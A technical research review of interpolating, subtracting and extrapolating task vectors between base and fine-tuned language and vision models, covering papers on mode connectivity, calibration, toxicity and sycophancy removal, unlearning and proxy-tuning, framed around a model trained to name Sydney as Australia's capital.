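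Newer and larger models mostly follow the same pattern. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found no barrier between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The loss fell steadily on the way back to the pretrained weights, by a total of 0.04 to 0.09 nats. But the paper found large barriers for two other descendants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had gone through long further pretraining on code or mathematics. Along their lines the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats, so the correct next token became roughly 800 to 2,400 times less probable on average. Models with a common ancestor can therefore still have a barrier between them if later training moves the weights too far.

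### The first-order approximation

Distance matters because a smooth function looks nearly straight when seen from close enough. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain their results, drawing on a theory called lazy training. According to that theory, a sufficiently wide network can learn a task with such small changes to its weights that its outputs respond to them almost linearly. In the notation used here,

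f(θ0 + ατ) ≈ f(θ0) + αJτ

As before, θ0 is the base weights, τ is the task vector and α is the interpolation coefficient. The function f gives the model's outputs for one fixed prompt, such as the logits of all the tokens in its vocabulary. The Jacobian J has a row for each output and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight increases, starting from θ0. Multiplying J by τ adds up the effects of all the weight changes. The result for each output is how far it would move between α = 0 and α = 1 if it kept changing at its initial rate.

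The approximation leaves out terms in α² and higher powers, which matter less when the task vector is small. Halving every entry of τ halves Jτ but cuts the largest omitted term to a quarter.

Suppose the margin between "Canberra" and "Sydney" is +4 in the base model and −2 in the fine-tuned one. If the approximation held exactly, the margin would be 4 − 6α, which is +1 at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 2/3.

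The formula also predicts what mixing the weights should do. At α = 1 it gives Jτ ≈ f(θ1) − f(θ0), and substituting this back gives

f(θ(α)) ≈ (1 − α)f(θ0) + αf(θ1)

Mixing the weights of the two models should have nearly the same effect as mixing their logits. An experimenter can check this by running both models and comparing their averaged logits with those of the model at α = 0.5. In a similar comparison, Rofin and colleagues moved GPT-2 Large's weights by a multiple of the difference between the positive and negative models' weights. They then went back to the original weights and added the same multiple of the difference between those two models' logits to GPT-2 Large's logits. For multiples between 0 and 1, the two methods gave almost identical curves for sentiment and perplexity.

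The models along a line can all work even where this approximation is poor, because outputs can change nonlinearly without becoming bad. Rofin and colleagues point out that their control over sentiment doesn't need a constant rate of change, only one that keeps the same sign. Even when logits change linearly, the answers don't. Under greedy decoding, the margin of 4 − 6α would give "Canberra" every time below α = 2/3 and "Sydney" every time above it.

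### Whether a barrier indicates a different mechanism

If most fine-tuned models have a clear path back to their base, the lack of one might mean that fine-tuning changed something fundamental. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) argue for a version of this claim in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, a model that recognizes birds by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because changing the background hurts only the second model's performance.

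Lubana and colleagues controlled which feature a network used by adding a small box to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The box's position indicated the category. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while networks trained without it had to use the picture itself. The researchers found curved paths of low loss between the two kinds of network but no straight ones, even after reordering neurons. They conjecture that if two models both do well on the same data and no straight low-loss path joins them, even after such reordering, the models must use different mechanisms.

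Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the case of the two capitals. They took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually remained linearly connected to the original and kept following the box whenever one appeared. In one experiment, 60 percent of the original training images contained a box. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the network classified 75.7 percent of the clean images correctly. But when the team kept the box and swapped the picture for one from another category, the network gave the box's category 83.4 percent of the time, a reliance that its accuracy on clean images had not revealed. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box.

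The team then designed a training method to create a barrier between the new and old networks, with a second term that makes the network treat images with and without the box alike. This cut the 83.4 percent to 8.75 percent, about what guessing among ten categories would give. Accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged at 74.1 percent.

Although a missing straight path suggests that two models use different mechanisms, a clear path doesn't show that they use the same ones, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model with two weights has to predict y from two inputs that are always equal to each other and to y. One model uses only the first input, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). Every mixture of the two also predicts y perfectly, so there is no barrier between them, but the two models will make different predictions if the inputs differ.

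The evidence is also narrow. Lubana and colleagues proved the claim only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and otherwise tested it on small image networks. They cite similar findings by Juneja and colleagues for text classifiers. The conjecture also concerns two models that both do well on the same data, but the base model and the Sydney model cannot both do well on questions about Australia's capital. They might both do well on general text, but a barrier there would be evidence of broad changes in the network and reveal little about one belief. Instruction tuning changes much more of a model's behaviour than training on a single fact does, and it produced no barrier in the four models described above. I therefore expect no barrier in most experiments on a single fact, whether fine-tuning suppressed the old answer or replaced it.

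### Abilities that return at the halfway point

A clear path between the checkpoints doesn't show what the models along it can do. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tested this in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model to match photographs of 200 kinds of bird with their names, then moved the weights back toward the base model in quarter steps. At each step they tested it on those birds and on 348 kinds it had not seen in fine-tuning. The scores below are the percentage of photographs for which the model ranked the correct text first. In the last column, the text described the bird without naming it.

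| α | Trained birds, by name | Other birds, by name | Other birds, by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 | 15.1 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 71.6 | 13.7 |

Fine-tuning lowered the model's score at naming other birds by 11.4 points. Moving the weights halfway back to the base model recovered 94 percent of that loss and kept the whole gain on the trained birds. More than 90 percent of the gain was already present at α = 0.25, where the model had lost nothing, while over half of the loss came in the last quarter of the way to the fine-tuned model. A second model, trained on names and descriptions together, followed much the same pattern. Onda and colleagues ran this sweep with one random seed, one pretrained model and one set of training data, so the exact percentages may not hold in other setups.

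These results show why it is risky to call an ability "lost" after testing only the fine-tuned model. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning suppressed the ability rather than removed it. At α = 0.5, the weights are an average of the base and fine-tuned weights, so an ability can come back even if the fine-tuned network no longer had the structures behind it.

### Between pretrained and instruction-tuned models

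Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured how instruction tuning affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. To calculate expected calibration error, they sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

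The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, at points on the straight line from its pretrained weights to its instruction-tuned weights. The knowledge test is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. The last column comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count.

| α | Knowledge test, % correct | Calibration error | Instructions followed, % |
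|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 34.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.0 | 0.27 | 46.4 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 75.1 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 |

Halfway along, the model knew more than either parent and had about half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned model, but it was much worse at following instructions. The best value of α therefore depends on what the model is for. It also depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, going back only a tenth of the way removed over 70 percent of the calibration error that instruction tuning had added on a set of reasoning tasks, but the share of instructions followed fell from 73 to 39 percent. (For Llama, Hu and colleagues used a slightly curved path instead of a straight one.)

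In one of their results, the share of instructions followed on the straight line for Qwen2.5-7B went from 43 percent at α = 0.3 to 27 percent at 0.4, 50 percent at 0.5 and 33 percent at 0.6. An error in the files or test settings seems more likely than a real zigzag, because knowledge scores changed smoothly over the same range. So did instruction-following on the curved path, which should pass through very similar weights. Anyone looking for the point at which an answer returns should repeat a surprising measurement before interpreting it.

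Safety training was especially fragile. On a test of toxic language where higher is safer, Gemma-3-12B scored 43.2 before instruction tuning and 86.4 after it. At α = 0.9 the score had already fallen to 58.2. When the base model is the safer of the two, moving back towards it improves safety. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical conversations, after which it complied with 30 percent of the harmful requests in one test set. Merging it back towards the original model reduced this to 0.3 percent without lowering its medical score.

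### Gradual changes in style and a sudden change in reasoning

Some properties of generated text change smoothly as the weights are interpolated. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained pairs of LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B toward opposite styles, such as polite and impolite. They interpolated between the two adapters in each pair, generated three continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the text with a classifier. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost linearly. Sentiment and humour also rose smoothly but levelled off near one or both ends. No interpolated model had higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than the worse of the two fine-tuned models it was made from.

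These scores are averages over thousands of texts, each of which can be a little more or less polite. A model's answer about a capital city is one choice between two names, so the next experiment may be a closer comparison.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, interpolated between two versions of Qwen3-4B: "Instruct", which answers directly, and "Thinking", which writes out a long chain of reasoning first. Neither is the other's base model, so here 0 means Instruct and 1 means Thinking. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 1.4 percent of responses contained a separate reasoning passage at 0.4, 60 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.6. The two sets of weights were very close, closer than any other pair of Qwen3-4B models the team compared, so a short distance between checkpoints does not guarantee that behaviour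 will change gradually.

Accuracy on the same problems changed much more gradually. It rose from 47 percent for Instruct to 56 at 0.4, before the reasoning passages appeared, then to 71 at 0.6 and 80 for Thinking. An experimenter who counted only reasoning passages would have seen a sudden switch at the midpoint and missed the earlier improvement.

In the middle of this line, the model at 0.5 also scored only 69 percent on IFEval, below both Instruct at 84 and Thinking at 87. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that limit the length of the reply, because models in the first part of the line wrote at great length without separating their reasoning from their answer. At 0.4 the average response was more than five times as long as Instruct's. If "Canberra" returned in a model like this one, the experimenter would need to check whether other answers of the same kind had also become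 unreliable, because a general disturbance could change the stated capital, and that change would not be evidence about the model's belief.

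## Subtracting a task vector

Negation sets α below 0, which moves the weights past the base model, where the formula no longer guarantees any particular answer. Researchers mostly use negation to remove unwanted behaviour. They train a copy of a model to behave badly, then subtract the resulting task vector from the original.

### Three kinds of subtraction

"Subtracting a task vector" can mean three operations. In the table, θ0 is the base model, θ1 is the fine-tuned model, and τ is its task vector. A separate fine-tuning run from the same base gives another vector, τ′, and λ is the strength of the subtraction.

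| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a model's own task vector | θ1 − τ | The base model exactly |
| Subtracting the vector from the base | θ0 − λτ | A model at α = −λ |
| Subtracting a separately learned vector from the model under study | θ1 − λτ′ | A model that is usually off the line through θ0 and θ1 |

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines negation as subtracting the task vector from the fine-tuned weights, which gives back the pretrained model. The paper proves that the "negated" network probably has a higher expected error on the task than the fine-tuned one, but this only compares the model before and after fine-tuning.

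Separately learned vectors are common in unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some of a model's training data. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, θ_full − (θ_fgt − θ0), where θ_full is the weights after training on all the data and θ_fgt is the weights after training on only the part to be forgotten. *Unmerge* (2026) avoids the extra training run by constructing the vector from the inputs the model should forget.

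Subtracting a separate vector can bring a model close to its base or take it further away. Suppose two runs teach "Sydney" from different documents and produce vectors of equal length. Subtracting the second vector from the first model gives θ0 + τ − τ′, whose distance from the base is

√(2 − 2c) × the length of τ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). With c = 0.9 the distance is 0.45 times the length of τ, so the model has gone more than halfway back and the return of "Canberra" would be no surprise. With c = 0.5 it is exactly as far from the base as before, and with c = 0 it is 1.41 times as far. If "Canberra" returned in one of these last two cases, closeness to the base would not explain it. Perhaps both runs made the same few changes that matter to the answer, or perhaps the subtraction disturbed the answer in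 some other way.

### Toxic text and image recognition

Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation together with task vectors. In their main language experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. They generated 1,000 continuations of a provocative opening from each model and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic ones. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text as a control, because the edit should leave performance there unchanged.

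| Model | Toxic generations, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

The random vector had no effect even though it matched the task vector's magnitude in every layer, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Gradient ascent reverses training, adjusting the weights to make the toxic comments less probable. It removed the toxic text by making the model unable to predict ordinary text.

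The rise in perplexity is small partly because of how Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength of the subtraction. They tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's. The experiment therefore measured how far toxicity could fall within that limit. Toxicity fell less in smaller models, from 4.3 to 1.8 percent in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent in GPT-2 Small.

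*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* also tested subtraction on CLIP with eight image tasks, including recognizing car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. ImageNet was the control task, and each subtraction used the largest strength that kept at least 95 percent of the base model's accuracy on it. In the largest CLIP model, subtraction cut average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. Using a random vector instead left average accuracy on the unwanted tasks at 60.9 percent. Gradient ascent cut it to 3.9 percent but also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3 percent.

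The disastrous results above are for gradient ascent at full strength, and it did much better at reduced strength. Some interpolations between the base model and the one trained by gradient ascent offered a better trade-off between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than negation did.

The result for handwritten digits is particularly useful for thinking about beliefs. Subtracting the task vector reduced accuracy from 76.4 to 2.7 percent, well below the roughly 10 percent expected from a network that could not tell the ten digits apart. The network's answers must therefore still have depended on which digit was in the picture. Subtraction had left some ability to recognize digits and made the network avoid the correct label.

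Negation also worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had improved accuracy the most. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning brings little improvement, the task vector points less clearly towards better performance on the task, and its opposite points less clearly towards worse performance. They therefore consider negation a poor choice for removing a behaviour that the base model already shows strongly.

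### Contrastive weight steering

A vector learned from toxic comments may also record changes that have nothing to do with toxicity, such as a preference for short, informal sentences. Subtracting the vector reverses those changes too. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, try to remove them by fine-tuning the same base model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite. The difference between the two results is the contrastive vector:

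w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

Whatever the two runs have in common cancels out. If one run raises a weight by 0.05 and the other raises it by 0.03, the entry for that weight in w is 0.02. Subtracting a multiple of w from a model should therefore weaken the behaviour with fewer side effects.

One behaviour Fierro and Roger target is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To get training data, they instructed the model to be sycophantic or the opposite and collected its replies to simple questions. They then fine-tuned on the replies without the instructions. They found that the resulting vector could often change behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of questions more than activation steering could before general abilities suffered. It also reduced sycophancy introduced by a different fine-tuning run, while preserving that run's gains on its intended task.

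Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared contrastive vectors with ordinary task vectors in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They prompted two models to be sycophantic and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 100. They tested mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Model and edit | Sycophancy | Mathematics, % | Knowledge, % |
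|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unedited | 92.1 | 77.1 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary task vector subtracted | 32.3 | 76.7 | 67.0 |
| Contrastive vector subtracted | 24.9 | 77.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, unedited | 64.7 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary task vector subtracted | 10.5 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| Contrastive vector subtracted | 5.8 | 80.4 | 71.4 |

For sycophancy, the contrastive vector was somewhat more effective and did no obvious harm. The same method was much less selective for hallucination, or making things up. In Llama it cut the hallucination score from 97.5 to 3.3, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 77.1 to 0.3 percent. Knowledge fell only from 68.3 to 64.2, so testing knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage. Perin and colleagues had chosen each vector's strength for how well it induced the trait, then reversed the sign, so a weaker subtraction might have preserved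 more of the model's accuracy in mathematics.

Their own method needs no fine-tuning. It compares a model's average activations in replies that show a trait and replies that don't, then turns the difference into a small change to the weights. Subtracting this change lowered sycophancy to 14.6 in Llama and 3.1 in Qwen, with almost no effect on mathematics. But because this change isn't derived from a training run, it can't show what fine-tuning did to an old answer.

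### Selectivity and control tasks

An edit is selective if it changes only the target behaviour. How selective it appears depends on which control tasks the experimenter chooses and how strong the subtraction is.

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, repeated the toxicity experiment with Llama-2-7B. Subtracting the whole vector cut the toxicity score from 51.4 to 17.3 on one benchmark, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on another, ToxiGen. The average over four control tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and multilingual reading fell from 35.9 to 31.5 percent. Subtracting only the part of the vector that other fine-tuned models did not share lowered the ToxiGen score much further, to 32.1.

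Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, used two control tasks for image models: ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred categories. Averaged over 32 experiments, ordinary negation reduced accuracy on the unwanted task from 58.3 to 28.2 percent. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on ImageNet but by 13.4 points on CIFAR-100. If ImageNet had been the only control, as in the original experiments, the edit would have looked almost harmless.

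They also varied the strength of a different kind of subtraction, which can transfer an edit between models with different architectures. They measure how fine-tuning one model changes the similarity it assigns to pairs of images and class names, then calculate a change to another model's last layer that should have the opposite effect.

| Strength λ | Unwanted task, points lost | CIFAR-100, points lost | ImageNet, points lost |
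|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 35.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Doubling the strength removed another 12.2 points from the unwanted task but more than quadrupled the loss on CIFAR-100. Past λ = 1, accuracy on all three tasks fell at about the same rate, so further subtraction made the model worse and was no longer selective. Near complete removal, lowering accuracy on the unwanted task by the last eight points also lowered accuracy on the control task by 25 points. This method edits only the last layer, so the limit for ordinary task vectors may not be a strength of 1, but they probably also stop being selective beyond some strength.

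Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, found such a point in models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They began with a model trained on ten tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, they trained a separate expert from the shared base and subtracted its vector from the ten-task model. They tested the edited model 20 times on each of the ten tasks.

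At full strength, subtraction largely removed five of the skills while preserving an average of 58 percent of the success rate on the other tasks. It did not remove three others, two of which still succeeded every time. Subtracting the vector for either of the remaining two skills disabled every skill. At a strength of 1.5, subtracting any of the vectors made the robot fail at every task.

Wang and colleagues then picked the best strength for each of the five removable skills and tested the edited models from new starting positions. The robot never succeeded at any of the five targeted skills. Success at the other tasks fell to an average of 52 percent of its original level, ranging from 78 percent for one edit to 4 percent for another. Every edit seriously harmed at least one of these other tasks. Cosine similarity between task vectors did not explain why success fell more on some sets of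 tasks than on others.

Loss on recorded examples was also a poor predictor of the robot's performance. When the team added two skill vectors to the model instead, the loss rose less than under subtraction, but the robot lost both of the skills they tracked. In a robot, a slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, so errors build up. Something similar might happen when a language model plans a trip, since every word it writes affects the words that follow. An experimenter who subtracts a "Sydney" vector should therefore test whole itineraries as well as the probability of single words.

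Finally, Wang and colleagues retrained one of the edited models on the skill they had removed. After 250 steps it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a base model that had never learned the skill still failed every time. They took this as a sign that subtraction had masked the skill rather than deleted it. The evidence comes from one skill and one training run. The comparison may also be uneven, because the edited model had learned nine related tasks, which could have given it a head start if the base model had not learned them. A fairer comparison would use a model trained only on those nine tasks.

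### Subtracting a "Sydney" vector from the base model

These experiments removed broad behaviours and skills. Subtracting a false claim about a single city is stranger, because the base model already gives the right answer. In the earlier example, the margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney" was 4 − 6α. If that line continued past the base, the margin would rise from 4 at α = 0 to 10 at α = −1. Counting only these two answers, the probability of "Canberra" would rise from 98.2 to 99.995 percent. Greedy decoding would return "Canberra" in both cases.

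The larger margin might mean that the model now believes more strongly in Canberra, that it avoids the word "Sydney", or that its answers about cities in general have become distorted. The individual logits aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. On a training example with "Sydney" as the target token, gradient descent raises the logit of "Sydney" in proportion to one minus its current probability and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The base model gives almost all its probability to "Canberra", so early training pushes "Canberra" down about as hard as it pushes "Sydney" up. Reversing the change would then raise "Canberra" and lower "Sydney" whether or not anything else about the model's belief had changed.

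Other questions can distinguish the three possibilities. In each case the comparison is with the unedited base model.

| Test | Stronger belief in Canberra | Avoidance of "Sydney" | Damage to answers about cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which city has the famous Opera House on its harbour?" | "Sydney", as before | Another city, or a description without the name | Often wrong |
| Capitals of other countries | As accurate as before | As accurate as before | Less accurate |
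| "Is Australia's capital on the coast?", after a passage reporting that the capital has moved to Sydney | Takes more evidence to change from "no" to "yes" | Changes to "yes" as easily as before | Unreliable even without the passage |

The question about the coast is useful because a model can answer it without naming either city. Canberra is inland and Sydney is on the sea, so a "yes" would show that the model had used the news even if it could no longer write "Sydney". A "no" could still have another cause, since subtraction might have made the model rely less on any text in its prompt. To check, the experimenter could give it a passage about something unrelated, such as a company moving its headquarters, and test whether its answers reflect that passage as reliably as the base model's do.

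Damage might also follow a pattern. Fine-tuning a model to name Sydney as Australia's capital could teach it to answer questions about capitals with the country's largest city. Subtracting that habit would push the model away from largest cities and make it worse on France and Japan, where the capital is the largest city. Canada and Turkey, where it isn't, might be unaffected. An average over all countries could hide this difference, so the experimenter should score the two groups separately.

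Avoidance seems to me the most likely of the three possibilities at moderate strengths, because the digit experiment produced something like it and subtraction adds no new information about Canberra. At greater strengths, the robot and image results suggest that general damage would become the main effect.

Subtracting an assertion is also different from training a model to deny it. *LUNE* (2025) describes an unlearning method that fine-tunes on contradictions, such as "The capital of France is not Paris", or on rival claims, such as that the capital is Lyon. That method trains the model to produce a particular statement in place of the original, while subtraction only reverses a weight change. Subtraction might even make the denial less probable along with the claim, because "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" shares almost all its words with the claim used in training. The experimenter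 can test this by comparing the probability of the denial before and after the edit.

If the model under study already answers "Sydney", subtracting a separately learned "Sydney" vector might produce "Melbourne" instead of "Canberra". *CURaTE* (2026) describes this problem in tests of unlearning false information, where a model can move away from one wrong answer by giving another. The tests therefore reward refusals such as "I don't know". For the capital question, the experimenter should record the logits of several cities, because a lower logit for "Sydney" alone would not show that "Canberra" had returned.

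All these measurements need comparisons at several strengths. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would show how much any disturbance of the weights affects answers about cities. Subtracting a vector from training on another false capital, such as Toronto for Canada, would show how much of the effect comes from the style of the training examples. The experimenter could also train one model on "Sydney" and another on "Canberra", with otherwise identical documents, and subtract the contrastive vector. If the model still answered the Opera House question wrongly at a strength that left its answers about other capitals intact, avoidance of "Sydney" would be a better explanation than the format of the documents.

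## Extrapolating fine-tuning and emulating it in the outputs

When α is above 1, the weights move past the fine-tuned checkpoint in the direction of training. In a model trained to answer "Sydney", this should strengthen that answer, along with anything else the same training changed. A related method runs the base and fine-tuned models side by side and scales the difference between their logits, without changing either set of weights. It is a useful baseline for experiments on weights because its intermediate outputs depend only on the outputs of the two models.

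### Weight extrapolation

Zheng and colleagues noticed that models interpolated between an SFT checkpoint and its preference-trained successor usually score somewhere between the two. They then imagined that the preference-trained model was itself an intermediate point, on the way to a better model that nobody had trained. Their method, ExPO, calculates the weights of that better model:

θ2 = θ1 + a(θ1 − θ0)

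In the notation used here, θ2 is at α = 1 + a.

Their reason for expecting an improvement is a first-order approximation. Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model's replies match human preferences. For a small step beyond θ1,

Ω(θ1 + aτ) ≈ Ω(θ1) + a∇Ω(θ1)·τ

The last term is positive if quality was still rising in the direction of τ when training stopped. This is plausible because preference training usually penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point.

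ExPO improved all twelve models in the 2024 experiments. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's own, win rates adjusted for length rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. In another experiment, which varied the amount of training data, extrapolation raised the win rate of a model trained on 20 percent of the preference data from 12.9 to 21.3 percent, above the 17.3 percent of a model trained on all the data. With 40 percent of the data, extrapolation only raised the win rate from 14.6 to 16.6 percent, and even a small value of a made replies much longer. The preferred replies in the training data were longer on average, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned length as a shortcut, which ExPO amplified.

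The method also made replies worse when it extrapolated from a pretrained Mistral model through its instruction-tuned version, and extrapolating between two instruction-tuned models with different bases could make the resulting model collapse. A model trained to say "Sydney" has no obvious better version for extrapolation to reach. If its margin kept following 4 − 6α, it would fall from −2 at α = 1 to −5 at α = 1.5, and any side effects of training would grow too.

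In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation on reinforcement learning. They trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems for 500 steps, then tried to match each final model using only the first 15 to 20 percent of its run. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
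| Base model | 48.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| Line through two checkpoints' logits | 64.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Line through two checkpoints' weights | 70.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Full training | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

Wei and colleagues' own method, RELEX, finds the single direction that best describes the early movement of each block of weights, fits a straight line to the progress in that direction, and extends the line. They think it does better because it discards random fluctuations, which ordinary extrapolation multiplies along with the useful change.

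The errors from extrapolating eventually outweigh the benefit. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extrapolated from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 of a reinforcement learning run. Accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked when they extrapolated to about step 900 (α = 3) and fell beyond that. They also measured how well a straight line fit each weight's path during training. The typical R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was near 0.8 for reinforcement learning but only about 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of the same model. Researchers normally use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model a false claim, so the weights at α = 2 may poorly approximate those that twice as much training would have produced.

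### A fine-tuned model as a reweighted base

Emulated fine-tuning applies the change made by training to a model's outputs. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derive it from a standard description of reinforcement learning. Let p0(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives reply y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that reply. Training looks for the model p that maximizes

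E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p0)

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p0) over replies drawn from p. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart, and β sets the size of the penalty. The exact solution is

p(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model is therefore the base model with each reply's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

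Mitchell and colleagues then run this formula backwards. For any fine-tuned model p1, they choose the reward

r(x, y) = β log(p1(y|x) / p0(y|x))

Substituting this into the solution cancels p0 and leaves p1, with Z(x) = 1. The log-ratio is called the implicit reward, and it exists even if the training used no rewards. If we count only the two answers in the running example, the base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.982 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.119. With β = 1, the implicit reward is about −2.1 for "Canberra" and +3.9 for "Sydney".

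The implicit reward can be scaled or added to another model. Multiplying it by α gives

p ∝ p0 (p1/p0)^α = p0^(1−α) p1^α

Adding it to a different base model q0 gives

log q = log q0 + (log p1 − log p0) + constant

The constant again makes the probabilities add up to 1. In principle, these formulas apply to whole replies, but nobody can sum over every possible reply, so Mitchell and colleagues approximate the second formula by applying it to one token at a time.

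In the running example, the transfer lowers the receiving model's margin by 6, whatever that margin was. A larger base model with a margin of 7 would end up at +1 and still answer "Canberra" under greedy decoding. So if the new answer doesn't transfer, it might be only because the larger model started with a bigger margin.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on models from the Llama and Falcon families. For example, they took the difference between the chat and base versions of Llama-2 7B and added it to the 70B base model. On average, the combined models achieved nearly 70 percent of the improvement in factual accuracy that came from replacing the small chat model with the large one. Adding a large model's fine-tuning to a small base model mostly improved helpfulness. GPT-4 scored both accuracy and helpfulness. These results support the idea that pretraining supplies most of a chat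 model's factual knowledge and fine-tuning changes how the model uses it. They are weaker evidence about training on a false claim, which is meant to change the knowledge itself.

### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the same sum, which they write with logits:

s = s_M + (s_M+ − s_M−)

Here M is the large model, and M+ and M− are a small model after and before fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues measured how well the method replaces training the large model directly. With 7B models as M+ and M−, the method closed 91 percent of the gap between Llama-2's base and chat versions at 13B and 88 percent at 70B, averaged over five measures.

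The results behind these averages vary widely by task. On school mathematics problems, the 70B base model scored 9.6 percent, the proxy-tuned model 32.0 and the chat model 51.8. But on questions that invite common misconceptions, 92.3 percent of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8 percent for the chat model. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing the outputs may preserve knowledge that direct training damages.

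In one experiment, they tried to transfer new facts. They trained Llama-2 7B on news articles, which raised its score on multiple-choice questions about recent events from 28.4 to 37.2 percent. They then added the difference between the trained and original Llama's outputs to those of GPT-3.5, whose weights they could not access. This raised GPT-3.5's score only from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. GPT-3.5 may have gained less because its score was already higher, or because the shift was too small to change which answers it ranked first.

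The models normally need the same vocabulary because the method adds logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text. The paper used the 1B base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 to adjust Llama 3.1 8B. The adjusted model consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

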